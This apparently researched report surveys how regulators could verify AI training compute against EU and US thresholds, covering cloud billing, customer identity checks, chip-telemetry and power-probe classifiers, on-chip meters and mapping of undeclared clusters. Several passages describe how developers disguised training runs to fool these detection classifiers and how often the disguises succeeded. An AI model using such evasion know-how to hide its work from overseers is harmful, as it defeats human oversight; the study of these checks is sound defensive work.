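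An upper bound is more useful for clearing small customers. If everything a company did on its rented chips came to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no training run on those chips can have crossed the EU threshold. But a customer with efficient software may exceed the utilisation the provider assumes. To be completely safe, the provider would assume full utilisation at the speed for 8-bit numbers. For the 16,384 chips, that raises the bound from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the provider could clear far fewer customers.

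Providers can support either approval before a run or reporting afterwards. Before a job starts, they know how many chips the customer has reserved, and afterwards they know how many hours the customer used them. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could pause a run that exceeds its approved total, since they can already cut off customers. When Heim and colleagues wrote, US law gave no explicit authority to require such a pause for a model that someone might misuse in the future.

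Both designs become weaker when a developer splits its work across several sites or providers.

Another difficulty for the EU is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud company for usage records and submits them as proof. This should appeal to an honest developer whose estimate is near the threshold, but a developer that wanted to conceal its usage would not ask for the records.

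### How many chips it takes to reach 10^26 FLOP

To decide which customers to watch, a provider has to convert a threshold into a number of chips. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 FLOP. They don't give a peak speed with this example, but the other numbers imply about 630 trillion operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (60,000 × 7.776 million seconds × 0.34) ≈ 6.3 × 10^14

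NVIDIA lists the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers as 989 trillion operations per second, which would give about 38,000 chips. The implied speed is close to 624 trillion, the A100's advertised peak for suitably sparse models and twice its standard 312 trillion, but this may be a coincidence.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what Brazil and Mexico would need to train their own models. It uses 2,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 because it assumes 8-bit numbers.

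| Peak speed assumed for one H100 | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 630 trillion operations per second, implied by Heim and colleagues | 60,000 |
| 989 trillion, for 16-bit numbers | 38,000 |
| 2,000 trillion, for 8-bit numbers | 19,000 |

If a provider checked only customers with at least 60,000 H100s, it would miss a customer with 40,000, who could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 86 days using 16-bit numbers. If it started checking at 19,000 chips, it would examine more customers who stayed below the compute threshold, but a check at this stage can be just a few questions.

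### Identifying customers before they cross

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains how cloud providers could check their customers' identities, as banks do. The provider would track each customer's compute use and verify their identity before the total reached a set number of FLOP.

This resembles pre-authorisation, but it relies on a running count of the compute used instead of the developer's forecast. If the provider began its checks at 80% of 10^26 FLOP, a customer whose job would take 90 days to reach the threshold would have 18 days left. That should be enough time to establish who owns the company, but probably not to judge whether the planned model is safe.

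The count would also include inference, a problem that Egan and Heim leave open. A company with a popular chatbot could therefore pass 10^26 FLOP without training anything. An unnecessary identity check would do the company little harm, but if the provider had to refuse service at that threshold, the chatbot's users would lose access because of a rule about training.

Customers can give false names and addresses, so Heim and colleagues expect that in difficult cases providers may need intelligence reports on who really owns a company. Such thorough checks are affordable because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. The revoked US executive order provided for identity checks only on foreign customers. Ansari considers the method achievable in the near term, with coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

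### When the developer and the provider are the same company

A cloud company's records are convincing because the company has its own reasons to keep them accurate. A customer who used 7 million chip-hours would complain about a bill for 8 million, and the provider would lose money on a bill for 6 million. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside customer or provider checks their figures.

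Close partnerships have a milder version of the same problem. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners, such as OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both benefit from rapid progress. They don't cite a case in which this has happened.

Recommended measures include spot checks, extra reporting, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for compute providers. A register of chip sales would also help, because it would record how many chips a company had bought, though not how it used them. For a developer with its own data centres, a regulator could combine sales records with the utility's meter readings to get a rough upper bound on compute without using any of the developer's figures.

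### Recognising training from chip readings

To work out how much of a customer's total compute went to training, a regulator has to know what the chips were doing. NVIDIA's chips continually report basic readings such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings alone can distinguish training from inference and from work unrelated to AI.

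They took nine readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs included language models, image models, scientific calculations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The paper gives inconsistent counts of distinct workloads, but its counts of runs add up. They then built a classifier, a program that learned from labelled examples to recognise AI training.

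The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else. If those rates held for a cloud company with 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, the classifier would flag 99 of the training jobs and about 300 others. Those error rates would be unworkable if every flag led to a report to the authorities, but acceptable if the company used the classifier only on the few customers with thousands of chips and investigated before reporting anyone.

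Rahman and Tajdari also tried to mislead their own classifier by disguising training as something else in 421 of the runs. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier on the new disguises after each round.

| Test | Share identified correctly |
|---|---|
| First classifier, on the first round of disguises | 6–96%, depending on the disguise |
| Retrained classifier, on disguises it had already seen | 100% |
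| Retrained classifier, on unseen disguises, excluding those designed with inside knowledge of it | 95.2% on average |
| The same, including those designed with inside knowledge | 92.2% on average |
| Unseen disguises designed with inside knowledge | 43–87% |
| Unseen disguises that used several chips | At least 99.6% |

These results are much stronger evidence than earlier tests on cooperative users. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. However, the same two researchers designed both the disguises and the defence, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might think of better disguises.

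The tests were also very small. The largest used one machine with eight chips, and all the runs together took less than 1/200,000 of the chip time that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Training on multiple chips was easier to recognise, partly because the chips have to exchange data in distinctive patterns. That is encouraging for larger runs, but researchers haven't tested whether they can recognise training on a cluster of thousands of chips.

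A regulator using the classifier to estimate training compute would still have to multiply the time labelled as training by the chips' speed and utilisation, and then decide which jobs belonged to the same model. The classifier could help exclude inference from a customer's total, which would bring the upper bound closer to the true figure.

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips usually can't alter what the cloud company reads from them, but a company that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that in that case their method would need tamper-resistant counters, signed transmissions and protection for the monitoring software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues try to avoid this requirement in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) by measuring timing and memory behaviour that can be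 observed even when neither the computer nor its chips can be trusted. Their measurements indicate how heavily a chip is being used but don't give an exact count of operations.

### A probe that the regulator owns

An inspector could instead measure the electricity going into a chip with separate equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made five-second recordings at 10 million readings per second.

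Researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's parameters.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 runs in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other disguises but not that one. It caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the drop in power raised the fourth result to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one. They argue that the probe's much faster readings seem to make such disguises substantially harder than in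 Rahman and Tajdari's tests, but they misquote the earlier paper's average for unseen disguises as 98.2%. The correct figure, including disguises designed with inside knowledge, is 92.2%.

The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the same slowdown applied to a run of 10^25 FLOP, renting the chips would cost between $10 million and $23 million instead of about $7 million. The extra cost might deter a company that wanted to avoid paperwork, but it would hardly deter one that wanted to train a prohibited model.

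An independent probe is much harder to fool than software, but someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. They also set up every training run so that the five-second recording included at least one full update. A recording that short may not capture a full update in a large run, so inspectors might need longer recordings.

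### Meters and licences inside chips

Chip-level controls would let a regulator enforce its approval without relying on whoever runs the cluster. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip holds an allowance of operations that falls as it computes. If an official approved a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, each chip would receive an allowance of 10^21 operations, enough for about 29 days at 40% utilisation. When the allowance reached zero, the chip would stop working until it received a new licence, signed with a cryptographic key that the developer doesn't have.

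The design would spread up to 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but the whole system depends on one component. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that H100s already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed those counters to find faults and software can access them.

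A meter of this kind would also count recomputed results, which the European Commission leaves out and which can add about a third to the total. With that much recomputation, a meter set to 10^25 FLOP would wrongly stop the run at about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP of countable training. The official could set a larger allowance, but would have to either inspect the software or take the developer's word for how much the run recomputes.

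Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists the most useful ones for checking compute. "Needs research" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now |
| Cloud companies cutting off customers | Usable now |
| On-site inspections | Usable now |
| Identity checks on customers | Near term |
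| Cryptographic licences for chips | Near term if based on existing security features, but needs research to withstand determined attackers |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research |
| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If work had started when he published in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Kumar and Manning forecast that there will already be more than 100 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

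Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about controlling chips that inspectors already know about. They expect inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and chip-level checks to be sufficient together, because an official who was still unsure could cut the power to the whole site. Cutting the power would work even if the chip-level checks failed, but it would also stop every lawful job in the building. It therefore makes more sense under a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe than as a way to settle a disputed estimate.

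Researchers are also working on a way to check a report after training. In a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model's weights. An inspector could later repeat part of the training on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results matched the saved fingerprints. This would test the developer's account directly without repeating the whole run. Ansari rates the method as needing research, and Shavit leaves the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work.

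### Finding undeclared runs

The regulator cannot begin any of these checks until it knows where to look, and it has no figure to verify if a developer never applies for approval or files a report. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a map of large clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, mandatory reports from owners and chip sellers, and satellite images where necessary.

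Such a map would have large gaps at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has had more success identifying the chips' owners. It has traced 15.7 million chips to particular companies and assigns another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public information, so a government that required companies to disclose their sites would presumably find many more.

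A site with 10,000 H100s, large enough for satellites to find, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites could miss, would need about ten months. It would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so undeclared runs are a much smaller concern at the higher threshold.

If the developer releases the model, officials can also test it. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks that use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models that are supposed to be clearly below the threshold. The method is too inaccurate to prove a violation, as the nearly twofold error for Qwen-2.5 72B shows, but a surprisingly high score would give officials a reason to request records. If the developer doesn't release the model, the regulator may have to rely on whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues would extend whistleblower protection to cloud company employees,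 who may notice a large run that the developer's own staff are unwilling to report.
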